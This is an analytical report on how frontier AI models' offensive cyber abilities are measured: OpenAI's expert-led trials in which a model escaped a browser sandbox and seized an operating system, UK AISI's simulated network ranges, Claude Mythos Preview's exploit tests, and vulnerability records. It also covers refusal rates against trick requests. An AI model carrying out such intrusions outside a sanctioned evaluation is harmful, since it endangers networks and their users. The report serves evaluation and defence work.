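OpenAI's best evidence came from trials on a widely used web browser and a widely used operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised the trials for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

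In the browser trial, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and, after 29 hours, used them to break out of the browser and run commands on the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating-system trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened system within 12 hours.

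These results support most of the zero-day route directly, without the assumption that skill at puzzles carries over to real software. The flaws were unknown, the exploits worked, the targets were hardened, and no human directed the research.

The trials are weaker as measurements. Irregular argues that hunting for zero-days in live products can't serve as a benchmark, because the results depend on "system choice, timing, tooling, operator setup, and luck". OpenAI chose the targets and has sensibly withheld their names to protect users of software that may still have the flaws, but outsiders therefore can't judge how well protected the targets were. OpenAI also reported no attempt by Sol on the same targets. If Sol could succeed too, the trials wouldn't distinguish a Critical model from a High one.

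### How many is "many"?

The zero-day route requires success on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI reported success on two. If Astra had the same chance of success against every hardened system and OpenAI picked the two at random, a 22% chance per system would produce two successes about one time in 20, so the result can't rule out a success rate that low. OpenAI also describes its trials as "several" evaluations on software "including" the browser and the operating system. If Astra failed against other targets, the evidence that it could succeed on many hardened systems is even weaker.

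The other tests cover more software, but they lack other things that the definition requires.

| Evidence | Unknown flaws? | Fully hardened target? | Range of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | No | No, but V8's own protections were on | One browser engine |
| Replacement test | Not required, though Astra found two | Official browser releases | One browser |
| ExploitGym | No | OpenAI doesn't say | Wide |
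| Sandbox Bench | Almost all | No, separate components | 22 components |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Some | No successes | Wide |
| Expert-led trials | Yes | Yes | Two products |

Only the two expert-led trials required unknown flaws and succeeded against fully hardened targets, and ExploitGym's wide range can't make up for how few there are. ExploitBench, the replacement test, SEC-bench Pro and one of the two trials all concern browsers, so they add less breadth than four evaluations of different kinds of software would.

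The main counterevidence is that Astra did not break into any fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. Irregular doesn't say how many such targets it tried. Its tests also fix the model's token budget, whereas OpenAI let Astra work for more than a day with dozens of helpers. OpenAI's successes show that Astra can break into a hardened system, but the failures in Irregular's tests matter as much as those successes in judging whether it can break into many.

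The framework justifies the threshold by the danger of exploits "for all software", which suggests that OpenAI meant "many systems" to cover a wide range of products. The rating is easier to defend if the phrase means many computers. A single exploit for a popular browser could work on millions of machines, including those in hospitals and banks, so two would be plenty. The word "critical" raises a similar problem, because OpenAI plans its safeguards around three catastrophes, including the disruption of industrial control systems and other infrastructure, but describes no trial on industrial equipment.

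Evidence for the whole-attack route doesn't fill these gaps. Astra completed most of Irregular's simulated attacks, but its evasion score was barely higher than Sol's, and OpenAI reported no complete operation against a well-defended organisation.

The evidence therefore shows that Astra can develop zero-day exploits for some hardened systems without human guidance. It is reasonable to extrapolate that Astra can do so for many, because browsers and operating systems are among the most closely examined software in the world, and a model that can defeat both within two days can probably defeat others. But OpenAI stated this extrapolation as a conclusion, without the caution it had shown in August.

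### Combined evidence and precaution

The framework provides for "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a level. Astra's system card gives these thresholds for several biology tests but none in its discussion of the cyber tests. OpenAI instead relied on a provision that a rating reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

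OpenAI's reasons are that automated tests only approximate the capability and that closer investigation has to confirm their results. It also treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of a model. For Astra, this approach worked better than a cut-off on ExploitBench would have, because the different kinds of evidence don't all share one weakness. Astra couldn't have found the new zero-days by remembering old flaws, and generous scoring doesn't explain the results of the expert-led trials.

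However, outsiders can't tell what results would have led OpenAI not to rate the model Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had pointed out that the framework doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests. Without a rule set in advance, a company can give more weight to whichever results favour the rating it wants. That worry is smaller here because the Critical rating brought delays and restrictions, although it also advertises how powerful the model is.

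Precaution is a separate argument, and it doesn't require OpenAI to be sure. Let p be the chance that Astra really has Critical capability, L the loss if OpenAI wrongly treats it as less dangerous, and C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. The safeguards are worth having if

pL > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

If L is 20 times C, this is true once p is above about 5%. The framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so L could be much more than 20 times C.

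However, C isn't negligible. At launch, the public version of Astra refused to write even example exploits, and OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own weaknesses. But as with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI can relax the limits later.

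On this reasoning, the August statement was already enough to justify temporary restrictions, and the word "many" hardly affects that conclusion. The word matters more for later ratings, because Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale. If success against two hardened products is enough for that rating, a future model that defeats 20 would get the same rating as Astra.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating, because it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The scores in this section cannot support that judgement because they measure what Astra can do without its normal restrictions. The relevant evidence is how well the safeguards work. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would have to stop the 8.5%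 that Astra did not refuse.

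## The UK AI Security Institute's move from puzzles to simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading AI models before and after release, has used capture-the-flag puzzles to test their hacking ability since its early work in 2023. It later moved much of its effort to simulated networks, called cyber ranges, because its staff concluded that even very hard puzzles leave out much of what makes a network attack difficult.

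### Two scores for the same model

AISI's CTF suite has 95 tasks at four difficulty levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks.

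Mythos Preview scored lower in a later comparison. The Decoder reports success rates on expert tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview looks better therefore depends on which Mythos Preview score a reader uses.

Neither AISI's first report nor its later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the drop, which appears to be small. All four later scores match whole numbers of successes out of 105 (75, 72, 55 and 51), as we would expect if there were 21 expert tasks and each model had five attempts at each, as in AISI's first report. If the earlier score also came from 105 attempts, the drop from 73% to 68.6% was from 77 successes to 72. Chance or a small change to the tasks could easily produce that difference. The newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received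 after its first tests is an unlikely cause, because it did better on the ranges.

The margin of error depends on how similar the results of repeated attempts at each task are. If all 105 attempts were independent, a score of 71.4% would have a margin of about 9 percentage points either way. If a model always solved a task or always failed it, there would be only 21 independent results, and the margin would be about 19 points. The true figure is probably in between. GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is three attempts, which The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. Its 23-point lead over Opus 4.7 is much harder to attribute to chance, especially if both models attempted the same tasks.

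### How the token budget changes the score

AISI allows a model up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt on the two easier levels of the CTF suite, 50 million on the two harder levels, and 100 million on its ranges. A model that runs out of tokens fails, even if it was close to a solution.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how success rises as models use more tokens on seven benchmarks, including 71 CTF tasks and one of AISI's ranges. In the cyber tests, models received feedback on whether they had succeeded, so they could keep trying until their token budget ran out. Larger budgets raised cyber scores substantially, and newer models reached higher scores with large budgets. A low budget can therefore understate a newer model's ability more than an older one's.

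McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the full curve of success against tokens used. Results at high token counts show what a well-funded attacker could achieve, and results at low counts show what someone with little money could. A single score doesn't show this difference, or whether the model was still improving when the test ended.

AISI still uses a low token limit for one purpose, measuring the pace of progress. It estimates how long each task in its suite would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, called the model's "time horizon". With 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year.

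AISI says that without the low budget, the strongest models would succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Even with the budget, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. The suite is therefore close to saturation at the long end, and it can't measure how far beyond twelve hours, the length of its longest task, these models could go.

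The token limit makes results from different years comparable only in that every model faces the same rule. If newer models gain more from extra tokens, as AISI also found, a fixed low limit understates both the latest score and the trend. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest.

Mythos Preview also failed about three in ten attempts at expert CTFs, even though it had 20 times as many tokens as it had for the long tasks that it always solved. Either AISI used different tasks for the two measurements, or the time a person needs for a task is a poor measure of how difficult it is for a model. AISI gives the second explanation when it calls time horizons inexact predictors.

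### Why AISI built ranges

Before any model reached these scores, AISI had decided that it needed better tests. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes the problems AISI staff found with CTFs. Most run only on Linux, although an attacker on a company network will usually meet Windows. They contain a handful of machines at most and few false leads, and every machine can reach the others, so a quick scan reveals the whole layout. Designers also leave out long, dull reconnaissance because it would bore human players, but AISI wants to know whether that work would hold a model back.

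Ghanem acknowledged that testers could fix each of these problems by adding something to a puzzle, such as a decoy machine or a monitoring tool, but AISI decided it was better to build whole networks. Most existing cyber ranges it looked at were unsuitable, often because they had been built to teach a particular technique and gave the player little chance to get lost. Ghanem suspected that better ranges were rare because the people able to build them were busy defending real networks.

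AISI's ranges run on physical servers that each host many virtual machines, which are software imitations of complete computers. This lets AISI mix operating systems and put firewalls between parts of the network. It can also put documents on one machine that contain clues about another. A model has to keep track of what it has found, return to it later, and recover when an approach fails.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

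The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a small company network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. Cooling Tower is a range focused on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run industrial equipment. Both ranges assume that the attacker already has access to the network.

| Model | The Last Ones: complete solutions | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: complete solutions |
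|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |

Small gains in per-step reliability greatly raise the chance of completing a 32-step attack. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to complete the attack three times in ten, and at 98.4% to complete it six times in ten. That difference doubles the number of successful attacks, but a CTF score could hardly detect it.

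The average step counts suggest that the harder steps are in the later part of the attack. In its seven failed runs, the first version of Mythos Preview must have completed about 18 steps on average. If every step had been equally likely to stop it, the average would have been about 12. This information is useful to defenders and would not appear if AISI reported only complete solutions.

Ten runs are too few to rank the models precisely. A model with a constant success rate of 45% would solve the range three times or fewer in about 27% of ten-run tests, and six times or more in about 26%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may be better than both the older one and GPT-5.5, but these counts don't establish that. All ten runs also use the same network, so they measure how reliably a model can defeat that network but are weak evidence of how many others it could defeat.

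AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its ability to attack industrial systems was hardly tested. The newer version's three solutions are better evidence of that ability, since a model must get through both the office and industrial parts to complete the range, but they come from a single simulated site.

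AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. Neither range had active defenders or penalized a model for setting off an alarm, so AISI said it could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended systems.

### Zero Energy

AISI built its next ranges to be harder. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber security, reviewed the design.

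Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for the model to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its network as having three separately managed parts (corporate, management and research). Its protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitors each machine for malicious activity, and a special workstation for administrators. The model started on a machine with hacking tools but no login details for the company's network. It had to recover the hash, or scrambled form, of the main administrator's password in the research part, which would give it control of the Windows machines there.

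GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a computing infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

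Twelve successes in twelve runs would have less than a 5% chance of happening if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%. That result is much stronger evidence of reliability than one success in 12 or 16 attempts, which was enough for full credit in some of OpenAI's tests.

The range was also saturated the first time AISI used it, because both Astra models got the maximum score. Time and cost still distinguish the models, since GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as its predecessor and cost 60% less. Its best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the range, but *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that this compares the time to pass a test with the time to build one.

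The score also depends on the token budget, and GPT-6.2 Astra could have scored anywhere from 0% to 100% on the same network under different limits. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have failed under the 50-million limit that AISI uses for expert CTFs. Its cheapest run probably used more than 20 million tokens, if cost rises in proportion to tokens, so the model would very likely have scored zero under the 2.5-million limit.

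For the same reason, Sol's score of zero doesn't show how far behind it was. AISI says that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. It may have failed at one obstacle or at many. The Last Ones gives partial credit for each of its 32 steps. Partial credit is harder to give in a network with no planned route, because the testers don't know the steps in advance.

Zero Energy still separated the models far better than Irregular's Atomic Challenges, on which Sol had come fairly close to Astra. This may be because, by AISI's reading of the runs, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools to get past the defences. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

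### The router mistake and other limits

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. They still had no passwords, but AISI regards this as equivalent to being an attacker who already has a foothold.

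Other conditions of the test limit what the result can support.

| Condition | What the result therefore can't show |
|---|---|
| The router accepted disguised connections | Whether the models could have broken in from outside |
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | What an ordinary user could do with the public version |
| No security team watched or responded | Whether the models could stay hidden or keep their access |
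| Some Windows protections were off, including one for stored login secrets | Whether they could defeat a fully hardened Windows network |
| The machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards | Whether a fully updated network would have stopped them |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | How they would do in a typical company |
| The goal was to recover one password hash | Whether they could go on to steal data or cause damage |

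The Windows protections were missing because they don't work well inside the nested virtual machines AISI uses to build its ranges. AISI had chosen nested virtual machines because they allowed it to include Windows at all, which made the test more realistic in that respect but less realistic without the protections.

Despite the router mistake, Zero Energy is still a harder version of AISI's earlier ranges, which also began with access to the network. The mistake did remove the new part of the test, the break-in. A real network might contain a similar mistake, and finding mistakes is part of an attacker's job. But we can't assume that the models would have found another way in, since GPT-5.3-Codex did not when OpenAI removed the stray key from its Cyber Range scenario. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

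The result is still significant. Both models started with internal access but no passwords, and without human help they repeatedly took over a network whose designers had tried to leave no way through. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" because it gave the models a fixed budget of effort and a simple set-up. That description fits the models' ability on this network well, but it works less well as a prediction about real companies, because several conditions in the table made the models' work easier.

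AISI also said that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. They are relevant to the whole-attack route in OpenAI's definition, which requires "end-to-end novel strategies" against "hardened targets", given only a general goal. There is good evidence for "novel", since the models did original research. AISI gave the models a precise goal rather than a general one, but told them nothing about how to reach it. "End-to-end" is harder to defend because the models skipped the break-in and stopped at a password hash, and "hardened" is only partly right because some standard protections were off. Zero Energy is better evidence for this route to Critical than anything OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, but it is still incomplete.

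### What ranges still leave out

Ranges fix the two main weaknesses of CTFs for judging network attacks by requiring a model to combine many skills and to keep going for hours without losing track.

Ranges have been much slower to include defenders. Ghanem said in early 2025 that a model's ability to avoid being caught was probably the first thing to check in evaluating these risks. In April 2026, AISI was planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time response. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody to investigate an alert. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give defenders time to act if they noticed anything.

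Other evidence suggests that it might. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested earlier AI systems on networks with defended machines. The systems sometimes changed their attack code to get past the defences, but they left warning signs and their results varied widely from run to run. Evasion was also Astra's weakest area in Irregular's short tasks.

However, many organisations might miss the signs of an attack. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises in which human testers from a US government agency attacked two critical infrastructure operators. Only one operator's security team detected and contained the first intrusion, and the testers eventually gained control of both networks. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often attacks go undetected, but they show that an undefended simulated network can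 sometimes be realistic.

Ranges also omit most of what happens before an attacker reaches the network, and they have no real employees to deceive. Ghanem said that AISI's cyber team had cut back on studies of phishing because it thought the risk was already well established and wanted to use its staff where less was known. This is a sensible way to divide up research, but it means that a range score covers only part of the cyber risk that AISI recognises. Someone who reads the score as "cyber capability" will miss the rest. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on Zero Energy, although a person could supply a stolen password or steer the model away from dead ends.

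### The NCSC's call for a response

On the day AISI released the results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations that progress in AI had changed the risks they face. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the advice to technical staff was to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours.

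The first piece of advice, to expose fewer machines to the internet, would make an organisation harder to enter from outside. The router mistake affected this part of the attack, so Zero Energy provides no evidence about whether the models could have got in from outside. Zero Energy supports the advice only indirectly. If internal defences are less likely to stop an intruder than their designers expected, keeping intruders out becomes more valuable. The same reasoning would also favour spending more on detecting intruders once they are inside.

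The advice on updates has little to do with the mistake, but Zero Energy provides little support for it. AISI emphasised the models' original research, not their use of old flaws, and it didn't rerun the test with newer updates to see whether they helped. Better evidence comes from tests in which models find or exploit flaws in real software, such as Irregular's FrontierCyber, and from the growing number of flaws that software companies have to fix.

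The NCSC had used that second kind of evidence a month earlier. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expected more incidents because AI could find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. Officials pointed to the hundreds of flaws that some companies were fixing in a single update. They also said that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation, so evidence from actual attacks lagged behind evidence from tests.

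The advice would therefore be reasonable even if AISI had never run Zero Energy. Its main drawbacks are the staff time it takes and the occasional faulty update, and it protects against human attackers as well as AI. Zero Energy mostly strengthens the case for urgency. That case rests on the evidence from the attack inside the network, which the router mistake left largely intact, and on who can use such a model without its safeguards. An attacker would have to get round OpenAI's restrictions, obtain approved access, or wait for a freely downloadable model with similar skills.

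## Claude Mythos Preview, its test scores and real-world results

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and write exploits. About 50 organisations initially had access through Project Glasswing, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). The programme let them find and fix flaws in their own software before models with similar skills became widely available. By November, there were seven months of records of flaws that people had found, fixed and exploited, so we can examine whether real-world results support the test scores.

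### What replaced the saturated tests

Benchmark scores played a small part in Anthropic's case for the restriction, and alone they would not suggest a leap in capability. The model got a perfect score on Cybench, which the system card then called "no longer sufficiently informative", and had saturated nearly all of Anthropic's other CTF-style tests. It scored 83% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from short descriptions, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6.

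Anthropic instead tested Mythos Preview on real software, including bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. The model received examples of crashes in 50 categories and had five attempts starting from each category, 250 in all. To succeed, it had to run its own code in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with the browser's sandbox removed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

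Almost all of the 181 exploits relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher after the removal. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had been using its attempts on the two best bugs but couldn't exploit them. The score therefore depends partly on which bugs the testers include.

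A second test covered about a thousand open-source projects and used a five-step scale to grade the worst crash a model could cause. Opus 4.6 caused one crash at the third step and none above it. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. It also caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, between two and four times as many as Opus 4.6. The gain was much larger at the high end of the scale, which requires exploiting a bug, than at the low end, which mostly requires finding one.

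Anthropic also had the model search for zero-days, partly to rule out memorised answers. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. This is strong evidence that the model can find serious flaws. But only a search by an older model with the same number of runs would show how much of the success was due to the new model rather than the size of the search.

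In outside testing, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, but it found no new way to escape a properly configured sandbox with current updates.

### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It distinguished vulnerability discovery (finding flaws) from exploit development (writing exploits for known flaws), two abilities that Anthropic had announced together.

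For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into a "Cyber-ECI", using a version of the method behind its general capabilities index. It then fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), meaning that the trend line would have reached its score about seven months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

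Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people had argued that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good. Several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, which hid the difference between GPT-5.5 and the stronger April version. Newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym were far enough from saturation to show this difference.

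The estimate depends on the choice of tests. Much of the lead comes from those two benchmarks, the UK institute's ranges, and a set of 405 financial programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Real attackers had already exploited all 405, so accounts of the attacks may have been in the training data. ExploitGym's makers estimated that only 60–70% of its flaws allow a full exploit, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, and it found that any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results. Anthropic built its own general index in a similar way, and its system card warns that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

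Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, so it looked at public records from 21 organisations. In April, the number of high-severity and critical flaws they recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline, and in May it was 262% above. This looks like evidence of a leap, but Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The number of flaws found is roughly

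flaws found = amount of searching × flaws found per search

A rise of 262% brings the figure to 3.6 times the baseline. A model no better than its predecessors would produce the same rise if organisations searched 3.6 times as much and the yield per search stayed the same.

The other evidence on discovery is mixed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers, and Palo Alto Networks said frontier models did a year's security testing in under three weeks. Both companies had received free access. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, got one low-severity flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier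 AI tools had already found what Mythos Preview would have found. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its practical advantage over earlier models was unclear and probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) went further, denying that the model finds flaws better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic was withholding details others would need to check its claims.

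### Why one number can't report both results

Suppose, for illustration, that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend at exploitation and on trend at discovery. An index that weights the two equally would put it 3.5 months ahead. A model that was 3.5 months ahead at both would get the same score, and so would one that was seven months ahead at discovery and on trend at exploitation. If the index gave exploitation a weight of 90%, Mythos Preview would be 6.3 months ahead, and the model that was ahead only at discovery would be 0.7 months ahead.

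These models would require different responses. Better exploitation shortens the time between a flaw's announcement and the first attacks, so organisations need to install updates faster. Better discovery gives attackers more unknown flaws, for which no update exists, so software maintainers need to search their code first and have enough staff to deal with what they find.

Epoch AI could put an interval around its estimate for exploitation but had no comparable estimate for discovery. The Cyber-ECI consists mostly of exploitation tests, so its interval leaves out nearly all the uncertainty about discovery. Readers who take "cyber" in the name to cover both will be too confident about discovery.

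Using the lower of the two scores wouldn't solve the problem, because some attacks don't require a model to be good at both finding flaws and exploiting them. A published software update shows attackers roughly where the flaw is, so a model that is only good at exploitation can help them attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The lower score is a reasonable guide to attacks with zero-days, but it understates the risk to organisations that are slow to update.

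Anthropic's decision holds up fairly well if we consider the abilities separately. The case for withholding the model rests mainly on exploitation, and there is good evidence that this ability jumped. Carlini and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The case for giving it to defenders requires only that the model be good at discovering flaws, so it matters little whether earlier models were nearly as good. The restriction was also reversible. Anthropic widened access in June, and by October it had merged Glasswing with another programme into three tiers of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

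### Choosing an outcome to check the score against

At least four outcomes could serve as the criterion for a cyber score, and each changes for reasons unrelated to a model's ability.

| Outcome | What it could show | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | Skill at discovery | Spending on searches; duplicates and false alarms; changes in how people register flaws |
| Flaws fixed | That the flaws were real and worth fixing | Maintainers' time; delays in reporting; incomplete fixes |
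| Exploits used in attacks | Use by real attackers | Who is watching; the delay before attacks begin; not knowing whether the attacker used AI |
| Losses | The harm that policy aims to prevent | Concealment by victims; differences in victims' defences and backups |

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the growth in recorded flaws to registrars clearing their backlogs and to more projects publishing advisories. Fixes can also be faulty. For *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two frontier models repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. They found that the models seldom closed every route to attack without changing how the software behaved.

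Losses matter most to a government, but they are the outcome that depends least directly on the model. Two equally capable attackers can cause very different losses if one victim has good backups and the other has none.

### The records for 2026

Security researchers give each publicly recorded flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. On 13 November, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 CVEs for the year so far. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) also reports that VulnCheck estimates attackers exploit a steady share of about 1.4%, and believes that searching with AI accounts for most of what it is seeing.

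The number of exploited flaws can rise steeply even when the share of published flaws that are exploited stays the same. If that share is 1.4%, the total of published flaws gives about 670 exploited flaws for 2025 and about 1,400 for 2026. Both figures are rough because counts of exploited flaws vary a lot with the definition. CyberScoop gave VulnCheck's figure for 2025 as 422, or 1%. For the first eight months of 2026, Google counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in that period, while Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counted 674 flaws of any age that catalogues had newly listed as exploited. Zero Day Clock deliberately does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because published records have grown partly through a rule change that let more organisations issue CVE numbers.

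The timing of attacks is more informative about the two abilities. Google's analysts attributed the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly weaponizing selected high-risk flaws rather than to a large number of new zero-days (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, while the share listed as exploited by the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. We would expect this pattern if AI had helped attackers more with exploitation than with discovery, which fits Epoch AI's results for models in general.

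But the pattern can't validate Mythos Preview's score, because few attackers could have used the model and nobody knows which of the attacks involved AI. Attackers might also have moved faster simply because they had twice as many known flaws to exploit.

Linking outcomes to one company's models makes the question more specific but leaves very few attacks to study. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the year's total, and finds that attackers had exploited two of them. At a rate of 1.4% we would expect about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 5% of the time. Many of the 442 are also too recent for attackers to have exploited them yet. VulnCheck treats the low number as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but successful private reporting would also produce a low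 number, because maintainers would fix flaws before attackers learned of them.

### What the ledger counts

Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's interpretation of the ledger became the most quoted assessment of Glasswing. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries as of 2 November. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed. Maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 that were not marked as fixed. Anthropic had yet to report 193 and had withdrawn 419, and the remaining 1,654 were duplicates.

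The figure of 217 understates the number of fixes. The dashboard Anthropic (2026) keeps alongside the ledger lists 629 flaws with a released fix. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared the two and found that VulnCheck had used the narrower ledger status. The success rate also depends on the denominator.

| Fixed | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 37,966 candidate flaws | 0.6% |
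| 217 marked "fixed" in the ledger | 5,083 ledger entries reported or fixed | 4.3% |
| 629 with a released fix | 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers | 12.4% |

VulnCheck and the dashboard also differ on the trend. VulnCheck reported that only 15 more flaws had been fixed since early September, while the dashboard's count rose by 208, from the 421 cited in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) to 629. The dashboard had shown only 97 in late May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

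Even the larger number is a poor measure of the model's skill. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step, so a real and serious flaw may remain unfixed because it is still in a queue. The dashboard also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. It combines results from all Claude models, so Mythos Preview's results can't be separated from Opus 4.6's.

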